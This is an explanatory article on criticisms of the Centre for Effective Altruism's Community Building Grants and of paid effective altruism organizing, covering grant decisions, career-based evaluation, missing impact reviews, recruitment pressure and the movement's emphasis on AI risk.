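# Criticisms of the Centre for Effective Altruism's Community Building Grants and of paid effective altruism organizing

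## How effective altruism organizers came to be paid

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and then act on it. Some give to charities with strong evidence behind them. Others use the same reasoning to choose a career working on a "cause area", the movement's term for a broad problem such as global health, animal welfare or the risks from artificial intelligence. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is a charity that exists to build this movement. It runs the EA Global conferences and an online forum, and supports hundreds of local groups.

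A local group is roughly a club for a university, a city or a whole country. Members meet for talks, discussions and an introductory course of about eight weeks. An organizer books the room, leads the discussions and talks with newcomers about their careers. Organizers began as volunteers, but since 2018 CEA has paid some of them through its Community Building Grants (CBG) programme, and other funders have paid students and graduates to do similar work. Critics object to how the funders judge organizers, how organizers recruit, the emphasis on AI and the sums involved. Much of this criticism concerns people outside the CBG programme, so judging any one complaint fairly requires knowing who, if anyone, was paying the organizer.

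### What a grant bought

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) set out the original terms in *Announcing Effective Altruism Community Building Grants* (2018). Individuals and groups could apply for $5,000 to $100,000, and CEA was especially keen on groups that wanted to move from volunteers to full-time paid staff. The default grant for a full-time organizer was $35,000 for a year's living costs, plus $10,000 for the group's expenses. Grants ran for three months to a year. CEA normally paid them quarterly and asked for a short report each quarter with an itemized list of spending. The organizer did not become a CEA employee, and CEA kept the right to stop funding if the work departed from the agreed terms.

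By October 2018, CEA had made 22 offers totalling $623,000 (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2018). Eighteen paid people to work on their groups, and the other four covered a project or general expenses. The average offer was about $28,000, well under the full-time default. The total was still more than CEA had expected to spend, because the applicants were better than expected and CEA had come to think the risk of harmful side effects was smaller than it once feared. CEA also said that within a few years the programme might support the equivalent of 50 full-time organizers, with more than 100 group members a year going into high-priority jobs. In September 2021, the programme was paying for about ten full-time equivalents in city and national groups.

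Grants still ranged from $5,000 to $100,000 when the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Community Building Grants* (2019) listed the latest renewals. Cambridge got funding for the equivalent of 1.5 full-time organizers for a year, and Oxford for 1.6. The Czech group got funding for 1.9 and a community space, while Sweden got funding for 0.6 for three months. A successful group could therefore expect to pay one or two people for at most a year before applying again.

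### Why pay anyone?

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had considered similar plans before 2018 and decided against them, and it gave its reasons when it launched the grants. The movement was small, and a group needs a critical mass of regular attendees. The best organizers also tend to have the best alternatives, and CEA did not know enough about the value of groups to say when such people should give those alternatives up. CEA also worried that paying a city's first organizer could entrench a middling group, because people rarely start a second group where a stable one exists. Without the salary, a better group might have appeared a few years later.

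By 2018 the movement had grown, some groups had impressed CEA with their results, and donors had more money available while important jobs still lacked talented people. A grant might therefore "turn money into talent". CEA also promised to treat the grants as an experiment, partly to learn whether organizers should do this work full-time at all. These points answer the first two worries reasonably well but do very little to address entrenchment.

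The argument for paying organizers is that it gives them more time for the group. Volunteers have to fit the work around a degree or a job, while a paid organizer can run more courses, meet more members one to one and help them with their career plans. Some of those members then take jobs in priority areas, or give away substantial sums, which they would not otherwise have done. Pay should also help groups keep going as students graduate and leave. Stanford's group became dormant in 2016 when its people moved away, and for a few years it had only one active member. In its current description of the programme, the Centre for Effective Altruism adds that organizers gain skills and contacts, and often move on to other organizations in the movement.

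In 2021, when CEA was recruiting organizers for universities, it made a rough estimate of the value of their work. It thought one of the best campus organizers might help produce around ten people a year with high-impact careers. If each of them creates an extra $2 million of value a year for 40 years, and future value is discounted at 20% a year, the ten are worth about $80 million today. CEA said the true figure would be several times lower, because some of these people would have found effective altruism anyway.

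The calculation depends almost entirely on the $2 million figure, which was based on a rough estimate from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization within the movement. But the conclusion holds even if that figure is much too high. Halving it, then dividing the total by four to account for people who would have changed careers anyway, still leaves $10 million, far more than a salary. That is why paying organizers looks like an obvious bargain to people who accept the framework. It won't persuade someone who doubts that organizers change many careers, because then the total is close to zero whatever the other numbers are.

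Open Philanthropy, the large grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, surveyed 217 people whose careers it expected to do unusual good for the long-term future. When respondents listed what had helped them most, they named local groups more often than anything else. This is some evidence that groups matter, but the case for salaries also requires that a paid organizer achieve enough more than a volunteer to justify the cost.

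Rose (2024), in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, offered evidence on that step from surveys of student organizers whom Open Philanthropy had funded. On average, the organizers said the stipends raised their motivation, hours and effectiveness, and some said they could not have organized at all without the money. Rose called the effect substantive but not enormous. The organizers also reported that other students often took a mildly or moderately negative view of the stipends, or that they themselves were reluctant to discuss them. This evidence is limited because it consists of self-reports to a funder and comes from students rather than the city and national staff whom CEA now pays.

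Open Philanthropy concluded that it should stop paying undergraduates, and commenters on Rose's announcement debated the decision. One, Habryka, replied that a funder who gives up cost-effective grants to look frugal is wasting money. Another, David T, pointed out that the surveys had shown only that paid students did more work, not that the stipends were cost-effective, and that a stipend might undercut a group whose whole appeal to newcomers is altruism. The point about the surveys seems right. A third, Jason, noted that without pay the job goes to students who can afford to work for nothing, which CEA's original case had not mentioned.

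### From open applications to a closed list

Anyone could apply for a Community Building Grant in 2018. In October 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) replaced fixed rounds with rolling applications and set a higher standard for funding, expecting to give only $50,000 to $100,000 in new grants before the end of that year. The reasons were partly financial. CEA had supplied most of the programme's funds itself and now wanted outside donors to do so, and its last fundraising round had brought in slightly less than it hoped. Open Philanthropy was one of those donors, and its *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support and Community-Building Grants (2019)* records $1,755,921 for general support and the grants combined, under a focus area devoted to global catastrophic risks.

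On 28 August 2020 CEA stopped taking new applications so that it could work on how it assessed groups and measured their impact. It expected to reopen around January 2021 but did not. New rules later in 2021 limited the programme to 16 cities and countries and 17 universities. CEA had picked nearly all the cities and countries because they already had the most highly engaged members, and the universities mainly for their record of producing influential graduates such as Nobel laureates, politicians and major philanthropists. One reader objected that the biggest communities had grown because they already had capable people, and that they needed help least. CEA replied that about half of them had no paid organizer.

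The universities soon left the programme for a separate scheme. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *How to join the program* lists fourteen places with CBG-funded groups as of September 2023, plus EA Anywhere, a virtual group for people without a local one. It also says that CEA considers only renewals, so new applicants cannot join.

Naomi N (2026), in *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program*, named the eleven groups that CEA funds in 2026:

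- the national EA groups of Australia, France, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland
- the EA groups of New York City and Washington DC
- AI Safety India

All of these are in places that were already on the 2023 list. Canada, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and EA Anywhere have dropped off it, and no new places have been added. The portfolio remains closed even as CEA hands the evaluation of grants to EA Funds, its grantmaking arm. A closed list lets the groups on it plan, but it also entrenches them in roughly the way CEA worried about before it started the programme, except that the entrenchment now covers the whole programme.

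Paid organizing has also grown beyond a single organizer with $35,000 to live on. EA Netherlands, for example, is a small professional charity with two co-directors, each working four-fifths time. They support about 750 active members, about 16 local groups and a co-working space in Amsterdam. The charity spent about €197,000 on operations over its latest grant period, including €135,000 on staff.

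### The other payers

A group outside CEA's list can apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which pays for many kinds of community projects. The fund began to consider salaries for group organizers in 2021, at CEA's request, and largely withdrew from university groups in August 2022. Besceli (2025) reports that it granted $1.4 million in 2024, including $375,700 (26%) to EA groups. The EAIF is part of EA Funds, which rejoined CEA in 2025, so this alternative to CEA's programme is now part of CEA. Besceli, one of the fund's managers, ran the CBG programme from 2018 to 2021.

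In autumn 2021 CEA launched its Campus Specialist programme, which took over university organizing. CEA employed these organizers directly, guaranteeing at least two years of work and a starting salary in the United States of $66,900 to $80,000 for someone with no experience. It also offered paid internships to students. CEA closed the programme in 2022. Organizers had rated other organizations' help above CEA's, and CEA judged that Open Philanthropy was better placed to fund them.

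CEA's more modest University Group Accelerator Program helped students start new groups by giving them a mentor, training and "sometimes a stipend", according to *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been Up To?* But *Retrospective* (Joris, McCurdy and colleagues, 2023) reports that 104 of the 112 organizers in autumn 2022 received one. CEA has since merged the accelerator into another scheme, which pays no stipend, according to CEA's *Organizer Support Program (OSP)*.

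Open Philanthropy's own scheme was the University Group Organizer Fellowship, which Bergal and Zabel announced in 2022. It paid part-time and full-time organizers of student groups, including groups about AI safety or rationality rather than effective altruism. By April 2024 Open Philanthropy had recommended about $5.87 million to the fellowship's members. Undergraduates in the United States typically got the equivalent of $21 to $27 an hour, at least by the end of that year. The fellowship stopped taking applications from EA groups after December 2024, and the whole programme closed on 22 July 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding*. That page refers EA groups to CEA, whose group funding covers things like food and retreats, so undergraduates who run EA groups are close to being volunteers again.

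| Payer and scheme | Who received the money | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| CEA, Community Building Grants | Organizers of city and national groups; at first also of university groups | 2018 to now, closed to new applicants |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | Organizers of groups outside the CBG list; few university groups after August 2022 | 2021 to now |
| CEA, Campus Specialist programme | CEA staff and student interns at selected universities | 2021 to 2022 |
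| CEA, University Group Accelerator Program | Students starting new groups, most of them with a stipend in autumn 2022 | From 2021; its successor pays no stipend |
| Open Philanthropy, University Group Organizer Fellowship | Part-time and full-time organizers of student groups, on EA and other subjects | 2022 to 2025; EA groups could apply until the end of 2024 |

Some criticisms apply only to the CBG programme, because they concern CEA's conduct as a grantmaker: how it decides on grants and renewals, how much weight it gives members' careers, the lack of a review of the programme's impact, and the closed list. Complaints about pushy recruitment, steering people toward AI risk and lavish spending are broader, and many of them come from campuses. CBG money did reach some of those campuses, including Harvard, Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge in 2021. But a complaint about a student group in 2023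 is almost certainly about a volunteer or someone paid by Open Philanthropy or the accelerator.

Open Philanthropy funded CEA's grants as well as its own fellowship, and Coefficient Giving still funds the CBG programme, so the criticism that paid organizing depends on very few donors applies to both programmes.

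## How grants are decided and organizers are judged

### Who decides

In the early years of the CBG programme, organizers who wanted a salary had almost no one to apply to except CEA. One community member complained about this on the movement's online forum, writing that AI safety researchers could apply to several funders, most with several decision-makers, while Harri Besceli, who led the CBG programme, seemed to decide alone which local organizers got paid. The community member advised private donors not to read much into CEA's rejection of a group, because perhaps only one person had ever looked at the group.

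Besceli replied that several people were involved. He guessed that he had put in 70% of the time spent on decisions, other CEA staff 25%, and people outside CEA 5%. In the latest round, he wrote the recommendations, two colleagues reviewed them, and two outside advisers read them before he settled them with CEA's executive director. The critic corrected the post, but by Besceli's own estimate CEA staff accounted for 95% of the time, so the more general worry remains.

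He also defended having a single funder. The programme made about 30 grants a year, worth roughly $1 million, and he thought a specialist who consulted other people would choose better than several separate funders. He expected that with more funders, more harmful projects would get money. If five funders independently consider a bad application and each has a 10% chance of approving it by mistake, the chance that at least one funds it is 41%. But having more funders also helps good applicants. If each funder wrongly rejects 30% of good groups, all five will reject almost none of them. So the case for a single funder depends on bad groups doing a lot of damage, and CEA had already said in 2018 that it had come to think this risk was smaller than it once feared.

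In late 2019 an anonymous critic, who had applied unsuccessfully to at least one of the movement's funds, analysed where community-building grants had gone. The CBG programme had granted about $1.4 million. Of the staff time it funded, 89.5% went to European groups, 9.6% to North American groups and 0.8% to Australian groups. Geneva (15.3%) and Oxford (12.2%) each received more than all the groups outside Europe combined. The critic also looked at two other funds that supported community building: EA Grants, CEA's scheme for individual projects, and the EA Meta Fund, the forerunner of the EAIF. Across all three, about 85% of the money had gone to people or projects with European ties, and just over half to those with ties to Oxford, Cambridge or London. The critic defined ties broadly, counting a grant for an Oxford graduate to study at Harvard as Oxford money.

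Joan Gass, then CEA's managing director, gave several reasons for the pattern. The movement began largely in Britain and the United States and spread to the rest of Europe early. Some of the strongest groups were there, and Europe had more national groups, which employ several people and so ask for more. She also published acceptance rates:

| Where the applicants were | Share accepted |
|---|---|
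| United Kingdom | 80% |
| Rest of Europe | 60% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 50% |
| Rest of the United States | 80% |
| Rest of the world | 65–70% |

Given these rates, it is hard to argue that CEA was turning down non-Europeans. The gap came mostly from who applied, as the critic accepted. CEA still bears some of the blame, because it had advertised the first round with only one forum post and one post in a Facebook group for organizers. The size of Europe's effective altruism community explains only part of the gap. A survey of local groups found that Europe had half of the groups, 57% of their highly engaged members and 72% of their new attendees, all well short of 89.5%.

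Gass also disclosed that about half of the applicants had already talked with the programme lead, and that CEA accepted 70% of them, against 50% of the rest. She suggested that people who had talked to him might have understood better what CEA wanted, but favouritism would produce the same gap. CEA did have a conflict of interest policy, and in one case it passed an application to other staff because the lead had socialized with the applicant.

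Only six of the eleven groups CEA funds in 2026 are European, so the geographical complaint is weaker than it was. The EAIF has rejoined CEA, which if anything strengthens the complaint about a single decision-maker. A group that loses CEA's support, as EA Berlin later did, has few other places to apply for funding.

### Careers as the measure of success

The Centre for Effective Altruism chose its first organizers by scoring applicants on general ability, understanding of effective altruism and the potential of their group, giving each equal weight. It decided to judge renewals mainly by the careers of each group's members. In a grant's first year, it would count the members who applied for internships or graduate programmes in priority areas and reached at least the interview stage. After that, it would count those who went on to work in such areas. The list of qualifying jobs was a somewhat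 broader version of one from 80,000 Hours.

In practice, CEA assessed career case studies, which were records of group members who went on to jobs with the potential to do a lot of good. CEA asked how promising each job was and how much the group had to do with the member getting it. A job offer of the kind 80,000 Hours advertises was evidence that the opportunity was promising, and a member's statement that the group had introduced them to effective altruism was evidence of the group's influence. This was much better than counting attendance, because a group could attract many people every week without changing what any of them did.

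It also created a conflict of interest. The organizer needed case studies to get another year's grant, and also advised members one to one on their careers. Only some of the jobs a member might take would make a good case study, so the organizer had a financial stake in the member's decision.

Suppose an organizer named Maya runs a city group on a $35,000 grant that ends in June. Tom, a member, has two job offers, one from an AI policy institute and one from a national statistics office. Maya suspects he'd be happier and more useful at the statistics office, but only the institute is on CEA's list. If his taking the institute job would give her one more case study and raise her chance of renewal from 50% to 70%, it would be worth $7,000 to her on average (20% of $35,000). Without lying to him, she might introduce him to two people at the institute and nobody at the statistics office, or pass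 quickly over the doubts he raises. Even if she advises him honestly, Tom has no way of knowing that she did.

When CEA announced the measure, it warned that organizers might push members to apply for jobs that didn't suit them, or come to believe that only career changes mattered. It promised to credit other valuable outcomes case by case, and required organizers to represent the movement well. These safeguards seem weak. An organizer can't know in advance which unlisted outcomes CEA will reward, so getting a member into a listed job is still safer. And Maya would meet the requirement to represent the movement well, though a bully might not.

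Besceli now agrees with the critics on this point. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, Besceli (2026) says it was a mistake to rely mainly on case studies when he ran the programme from 2018 to 2021, as part of a wider criticism of the movement's focus on growth. He compares the organizers to a university careers counsellor who keeps the job only if students enter particular professions, and says he would be very wary of sending students to such a counsellor. He finds it hard to tell what effect the incentive had, but imagines that it put organizers in a difficult position. His impression is that funders still commonly judge organizers this way, but he isn't sure.

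His admission is credible because he designed and ran the system. It shows that the incentive existed, but it doesn't show that many members took the wrong jobs. Organizers mostly believed in the careers they recommended, and would probably have recommended many of them without the grant. Still, CEA could have avoided the incentive by having someone with no stake in the grant do the career advising, or could at least have told members how it judged their adviser.

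The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has published one set of results from the case studies, in *CEA's 2020 Annual Review*. CEA surveyed 145 members of groups funded by ten major grants from 2019. It judged that 86 of them had taken significant action based on a good understanding of effective altruism. It then graded how much difference it thought the group had made to each of those 86, and rated 64 cases weak, 19 moderate and three strong. By that grading, the groups made a moderate or strong difference to about 15% of the members surveyed, and a strong one to 2%.

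Whether that is disappointing depends on how much a strong case is worth. If one person in a rare and important job does as much good as CEA supposed in 2021, three such people could justify the cost of all ten grants. But CEA also supposed then that one of the best campus organizers might help produce ten high-impact careers a year, and here ten major grants yielded three strong cases. The comparison isn't quite fair, because CEA was describing its best organizers and thought these grants a little less promising than its later ones, but the gap is still large. CEA also graded these grants itself.

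### The postponed impact review

CEA had promised an impact review of the whole programme, which these figures did not replace. In November 2018 it planned to finish the review in the first half of 2019. In January 2019 it said the review would probably take place around August, and in July it said by the end of the year. In October it announced that it had no plans to publish one before the end of 2020. Besceli explained that the work was larger than he had expected and that fundraising, assessing grants and planning had taken priority.

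In 2022 another long anonymous critique, submitted to a contest for criticisms of the movement, went through CEA's community-building projects one at a time. No review of the CBG programme had appeared by then. The critic found that CEA had also promised reviews of other projects, including EA Grants, and hadn't published them, so the staff of each new project had little chance to learn from the last one.

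The critic also compared CEA's budgets with its spending. For 2019, CEA had planned to grant $3.7 million through the CBG programme and EA Grants together. The CBG programme granted about $875,000 that year, and EA Grants less than $200,000 in 2019 and early 2020. The total was under a third of the plan, but the CBG programme's own shortfall is unknown because CEA never published a separate budget for it. The gap mattered because other people were making plans around these announcements, even though a funder who runs out of good applicants ought to keep the money. The EAIF was still sending groups to the CBG programme months after the programme had closed to new applicants.

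CEA checked the facts before publication and updated its public list of mistakes afterwards. The critic credited the managers who took over in 2019 with fixing many of the problems. Their remaining disagreement was over whether CEA should publish evaluations at all.

Max Dalton, then CEA's executive director, doubted that public evaluations were worth the staff time. He argued that CEA couldn't publish some of the most important findings because they concerned individuals, and that it answered to its board and funders, who saw more than the public did. He also thought that controlled comparisons wouldn't change his mind about whether groups were worth supporting, because Open Philanthropy's survey had already provided strong enough evidence. To learn how best to support groups, he preferred interviews, case studies and quick adjustments, because CEA had no outcome as clear as those measured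 in a trial of a malaria treatment.

Dalton is right about the cost and that a public report would have to leave things out, but the argument from private accountability is less convincing. If CEA's funders were getting good evidence in private, they would presumably be satisfied with it. Yet in 2022 a manager of the EAIF, the other main funder of city and national groups, complained publicly that the movement did far too little to measure its own outreach. The critic also pointed out that effective altruists expect other charities to publish this kind of evidence. Dalton tentatively thought such evaluations matter most for organizations that claim to be rigorously cost-effective and ask the public for large donations, perhaps a fifth of those in the movement.

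Rob Gledhill, who worked on CEA's groups team, said CEA had a reasonable but incomplete picture of how many people each group drew into effective altruism, and how deeply. It was unsure how many of them would have got involved anyway, and it had no good way to estimate how much this involvement benefited the world. He thought that scoring people's likely impact would be inaccurate and would create an unhealthy hierarchy among members.

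CEA answered candidly and conceded most of the critic's point. A group can't take credit for someone who would have got involved anyway, so if CEA is unsure how many such people there are, it is also unsure what the groups have achieved. The critic agreed that CEA needn't trace every member's effect on the world. It could start by comparing how many people got involved in groups with and without a paid organizer.

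### What the surveys measured

Dalton relied on Open Philanthropy's survey of promising people, who most often credited local groups. McCurdy, CEA's head of groups, has since made a similar argument from newer data in *Rekindling the Fire*. She cites the 2022 EA Survey, which the research organization Rethink Priorities runs, and an unreleased survey by Open Philanthropy. In these data, university groups were mentioned more often than any other community-building effort, and city and national groups ranked in the top ten. McCurdy also quotes Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy, who spent hundreds of hours studying what leads people into careers that make a real difference in fields such as AI policy, animal welfare and global health. To his surprise, the main driver in many cases seemed to be effective altruism and related ideas.

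All this makes it fairly likely that groups matter, but it provides very little evidence about whether paying organizers helps. The surveys reached people who had stayed in the movement or done well in it, and missed anyone who came to one meeting, disliked it and never returned. They also recorded what people believed had influenced them, and few people know what they would have done otherwise. Most importantly, the surveys didn't compare paid organizers with volunteers. If a student credits the Oxford group, we can't tell how much of its influence came from having a paid organizer and how much came from being at Oxford.

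Comparing a group before and after its organizer is paid doesn't show how much of the change the grant caused. The Centre for Effective Altruism reported that a grant had allowed an organizer to build the group at Brown University, which went from no highly engaged members to 37 within a year, by the organizer's own count. But the movement was growing, and such an energetic organizer might have achieved much of this unpaid.

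The obvious remedy, which a commenter proposed in 2022, is to look at what happened over the same period in groups that had no salary. Suppose we count the members of each group who start work in a priority area each year. The figures here are invented averages:

| Groups | Year before the grants | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got a paid organizer | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| Kept volunteers | 3 | 7 | +4 |

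The paid groups gained six members a year and the volunteer groups gained four, so the best estimate of what the salary added is two members a year. With a grant of $45,000, the full-time default in 2018, each extra member costs $22,500. Crediting the salary with all six would have put the cost at $7,500 per member.

This method works only if the two sets of groups would have grown equally fast without the grants, but CEA was choosing the groups it found most promising. It would help to check whether the two sets had been growing at the same rate for several years beforehand, or to compare the funded groups with groups that only just missed a grant. The critic suggested choosing at random which willing groups would adopt another group's methods. Gledhill liked the idea of such experiments but didn't want to assign groups to them, because a group's free choice to use CEA's services was one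 of the few signs CEA had that the services were good.

The numbers are also small. Ten major grants produced three strong cases, and one or two people could easily decide a comparison between ten paid groups and ten unpaid ones. So Dalton had a point when he said that this is not like testing a malaria treatment. CEA would have to count something more common, such as members still active after two years, and pool the results over a long period. It has had the opportunity to do this since 2018, because it has paid some groups and not others. Several groups have since dropped off its list, so it could also look at what happens when a salary stops, provided it checks whether the group found other money.

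### Other ways to pay organizers

*Consider donating to whoever helped you* proposes that people who have benefited from a community builder's work give some of their donations to that person or group. The idea is that members may be able to tell which organizers are doing well, even if funders can't. Funders currently send out many surveys to find out who helped whom. A donation is more convincing evidence than a survey answer because it costs the donor money. Such donations would also ease Maya's conflict of interest, since she would gain more from giving Tom advice he was glad of than from getting him into a job on a list.

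Membership fees are a steadier version of the same idea. Supporters cite the Literary and Philosophical Society in Newcastle, where more than a thousand members pay £150 a year. EA Norway already charges a fee, but between 2018 and 2021 it brought in only about enough to cover the annual general assembly. Most of EA Norway's money came from CEA, and its board raised the director's salary from private donors. EA Netherlands would need about €260 a year from each of its 750 or so active members to meet its recent operating costs, which is a lot for students to pay.

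Fees also suit some organizations better than others. *Don't panic about democracy in EA* includes the objection that they make sense for a body that serves its members, while EA Germany aimed its work at people just starting to get involved. Newcomers won't pay to join something they have barely heard of. Established members who take effective altruism seriously will give to whichever charity they think does the most good, which probably won't be their national group. When someone involved with the EAIF suggested that regional groups raise part of their costs from members, many groups objected that fundraising would distract them from their main work.

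This objection is strong against replacing grants altogether but much weaker against raising, say, a tenth of a group's budget from members. If long-standing members won't contribute anything, that is useful information for the group. A funder could also match members' gifts and give more weight to the number of donors than to the size of their donations, as one commenter proposed during the early argument over CEA's control of funding. Even then, popularity among members is an imperfect guide to a group's value. Members may give because they enjoy the company, and people whom the group put off will give nothing and won't explain why.

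Funders could also pay only for administration. A part-time administrator would book rooms, keep the accounts and answer emails, while volunteers led discussions and gave career advice, so the people giving advice would have no salary at stake. But leading discussions and meeting members takes up much of an organizer's time, and organizers were originally paid so that they would have more time for this work. The volunteers would again be people who can afford to work for nothing. Some conflict of interest would also remain, because the administrator's job would still depend on the group's results, and an ambitious volunteer may hope that a good record will lead to a job elsewhere in the movement.

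## Recruitment methods and the emphasis on AI risk

Both paid and volunteer organizers have to recruit people before they can help them change careers. Most groups use a "funnel" model of outreach, in which many people hear of effective altruism and fewer commit to it at each stage. Critics think organizers press people too hard to move to the next stage, and that too many of those who reach the last one have chosen to focus on AI.

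### From the freshers' fair to a new career

A university group usually starts with mass outreach, such as a stall at the freshers' fair, emails to students and an introductory talk. Interested students then take the introductory course, and the keenest meet an organizer one to one. The next step is a weekend retreat or an EA Global conference, where most of the people they meet already belong to the movement. The organizer hopes some will eventually change career. These courses can be large. In *We want to run AI safety events for you!*, andrewxcai, Sefika and colleagues (2026) mention a 126-member course at Yale that one or more of them helped to run, as well as a 50-person retreat that autumn.

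CEA now counts the people at each stage of its own programmes. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026) reported in *CEA is growing again* that every stage grew by 20–25% during 2025, against targets of 7.5–10%. Engagement had fallen moderately over the previous two years.

| Tier | Typical way to qualify | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring EA | Clicking a link in the newsletter, or viewing three pages of the website | 47,000 | 58,000 |
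| Actively involved | Finishing a course, or attending a regional conference | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Committing to impact | Attending EA Global | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| Actualizing impact | Holding a high-impact job after recent contact with CEA | about 2,250 | about 2,700 |

These figures are decent evidence that more people are turning up, but much weaker evidence that more people are changing what they do with their lives. Someone can enter the "committing" tier just by going to EA Global, and CEA raised attendance partly by sending more emails and moving its East Coast conference to New York. CEA lost its data source for the top tier in November and extrapolated the rest of the year. About 30% of the growth in that tier came from people who already had high-impact jobs when they first engaged with CEA, and Li and colleagues don't claim that CEA caused the other career changes. Some of the percentages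 for groups are also wrong. For example, highly engaged members at the pilot university groups rose from 36 to 84, an increase of 133%, but the table gives 233%.

CEA left the CBG programme out of the model because it hadn't tried to expand it and the programme's yearly data were poor. CEA guessed that including the programme would have lowered the growth rates somewhat. So CEA's main recruitment figures don't show how well the city and national organizers it pays are recruiting.

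### Who gets put off

In 2022 a student wrote a long post about why they had stayed away from the local university group, though they already knew about effective altruism and had read some of 80,000 Hours' advice. The group advertised walks with a committee member who would talk about the movement and give career advice, which reminded the student of a campus religious society. A friend at another university had taken the introductory course and raised objections in the first session. The organizers thanked him, gave no satisfying answer, and built the later sessions on the claims he had disputed.

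The critic also disliked that organizers read introductory talks from scripts and logged their conversations with students in a database without asking them. One organizer admitted that if some series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play those moves.

The critic's main worry was that groups would retain people who want to be told what matters rather than people who question the arguments. One newcomer might have heard plenty of strange, persuasive arguments before and want time to look for flaws in this one. Another might feel aimless and be delighted that someone can tell him what matters. An organizer who wants more highly engaged members will spend the evening with the second. That may be the right choice on any given evening, but if every group makes it every year, the movement fills up with people like him. Some of them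 become organizers and look for people like themselves. If each organizer produces two successors a year and then graduates, one organizer is replaced by 32 after five years, all selected in the same way.

The movement's leaders had recently ranked the skills it lacked, placing government and policy expertise, management and the ability to set priorities above technical knowledge of AI. The critic thought that people with some of these skills were especially likely to walk away, which would be a loss even for someone who cares only about results.

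One commenter replied that the example of Alice and Bob was pure speculation, and that it would be just as easy to invent a sceptic who joins and a follower who goes elsewhere. The commenter also thought that a few first-years calling the movement a cult was little reason to change course. An organizer who had worked in Cambridge since 2015 was more worried. At a freshers' fair, perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 students passed, and people at a nearby table overheard about ten groups of three discussing whether effective altruism was a cult.

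The critic is right that a group can't see most of the people it loses, but this also means that nobody knows whether those people think more carefully than the ones who stay. The critic suggested offering pizza to people who had dropped out in return for honest feedback, which would be a cheap way to start finding out. Pay is a minor part of this complaint, since volunteers can also read from a script. The critic mentioned that CEA and Open Philanthropy hired some organizers and that others had significant resources, but didn't say whether the organizers in these stories had salaries.

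### Recruiters who recruit recruiters

Another critic that year had worked on grants at the EAIF, though she wrote in a personal capacity. She thought university organizers spent far too much time on marketing, which she took to include running courses and dull jobs like booking venues. She guessed that more than 60% of them spent over 70–80% of their effective altruism time this way, and argued that the vast majority should spend less than half. She said the most promising members became organizers, learned mainly how to run a club, and then taught that to the next members. To outsiders this could look like a Ponzi scheme, because the group seemed to exist to recruit people who would recruit more people.

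She suggested that organizers work on something they wanted to learn and invite others to join, such as reading a research report, entering a forecasting competition or planning their own careers. This seems a better advertisement than a poster, because people who say a problem is overwhelmingly important are more convincing when they are working on it.

Her figures came from other organizers' five-minute estimates, and she asked for a proper survey. Her definition of marketing also makes the problem look bigger than it is, because it includes discussion courses, and students learn from good ones. Several organizers warned that a new group without outreach would never grow. One regretted neglecting a university group to build skills. Another commenter thought that a good student organizer might do more good through the group than in any later job, and proposed that two or three people focus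 on outreach while everyone else learned. This would address much of her complaint in an established group, but a new one may not have enough members.

She didn't distinguish between paid organizers and volunteers. But one commenter suspected that funders were asking how many highly engaged members a group had produced. If so, a group that depended on a grant would have a reason to keep marketing after its organizers got bored with it.

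### A convert's account

In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), a former president of Columbia University's group gives the clearest first-hand account of pressure. He describes taking the introductory course and, within about three months of getting involved, going to a conference and then a retreat in California. At the retreat, almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important cause. He knew too little to argue and had no time to read the other side. He went home prioritizing AI safety and calling himself a longtermist (someone who thinks that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority), but months later he decided he had been duped.

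By then he was running the group and treating others in a similar way. At the end of a course he led, he asked five participants which problem was most pressing. Two said AI safety, two said global health and one said climate change. He urged the two who had chosen AI to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and didn't follow up with the other three. He also ran a retreat for students from four universities and felt he had failed because he hadn't convinced any of them to take effective altruism seriously.

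One commenter said that two out of five was poor evidence of groupthink. Another asked whether people also need a background in climate science before they may care most about climate change. These are fair objections to Dave's view that the two had probably reasoned badly, but he still neglected the other three, which would have tilted the group toward AI even if everyone had reasoned perfectly.

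McCurdy, who then led CEA's university groups team, replied that CEA shared many of his worries. She said CEA most often declined to support a group because its organizers agreed with the ideas without understanding the arguments around them. CEA raised counterarguments when it interviewed applicants, she said, but some people still got through who shouldn't have. She defended retreats as a rare chance for students to think about how to live. She had often felt out of place at her first few retreats but still considered them hugely valuable.

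A commenter who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality compared its workshops on clear thinking with student retreats. The workshops were equally intense and deliberately made people more open to changing their minds. Many of the center's staff were convinced that preventing human extinction was urgent, but the commenter never saw them use the workshops to promote that conclusion. The commenter was alarmed to learn that organizers of student retreats were doing so. If the comparison is right, organizers could keep the retreats and change what they teach there.

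Dave was a paid organizer, but he said being paid hadn't made him take the role more seriously. His money most likely came from Open Philanthropy's fellowship, which he wanted to reform and which McCurdy named as the main source of pay for student organizers. A commenter raised a subtler danger, that students who expect more funding for promoting AI safety may gradually come to believe in it because promoting something they doubt is uncomfortable.

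### Where the emphasis on AI comes from

Dave blamed the introductory course as well as the retreats, and CEA's description of the syllabus gives him some support. Zach Robinson outlined the course in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* (2024), soon after he became CEA's chief executive. The first three weeks use global health and animal welfare to teach students about differences in impact and about concern for others. The next three cover the idea that this may be history's most important century, then longtermism and the risks from AI. The last weeks encourage students to think for themselves and look at less common causes. A student could easily come away thinking that the course uses global health to illustrate a way of reasoning that leads to AI.

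The 2023 EA Global conferences also emphasized existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential). A third of the main-stage content wasn't about a particular cause. Of the rest, 64% dealt with existential risks, 21% with global health and development, and 15% with animal welfare.

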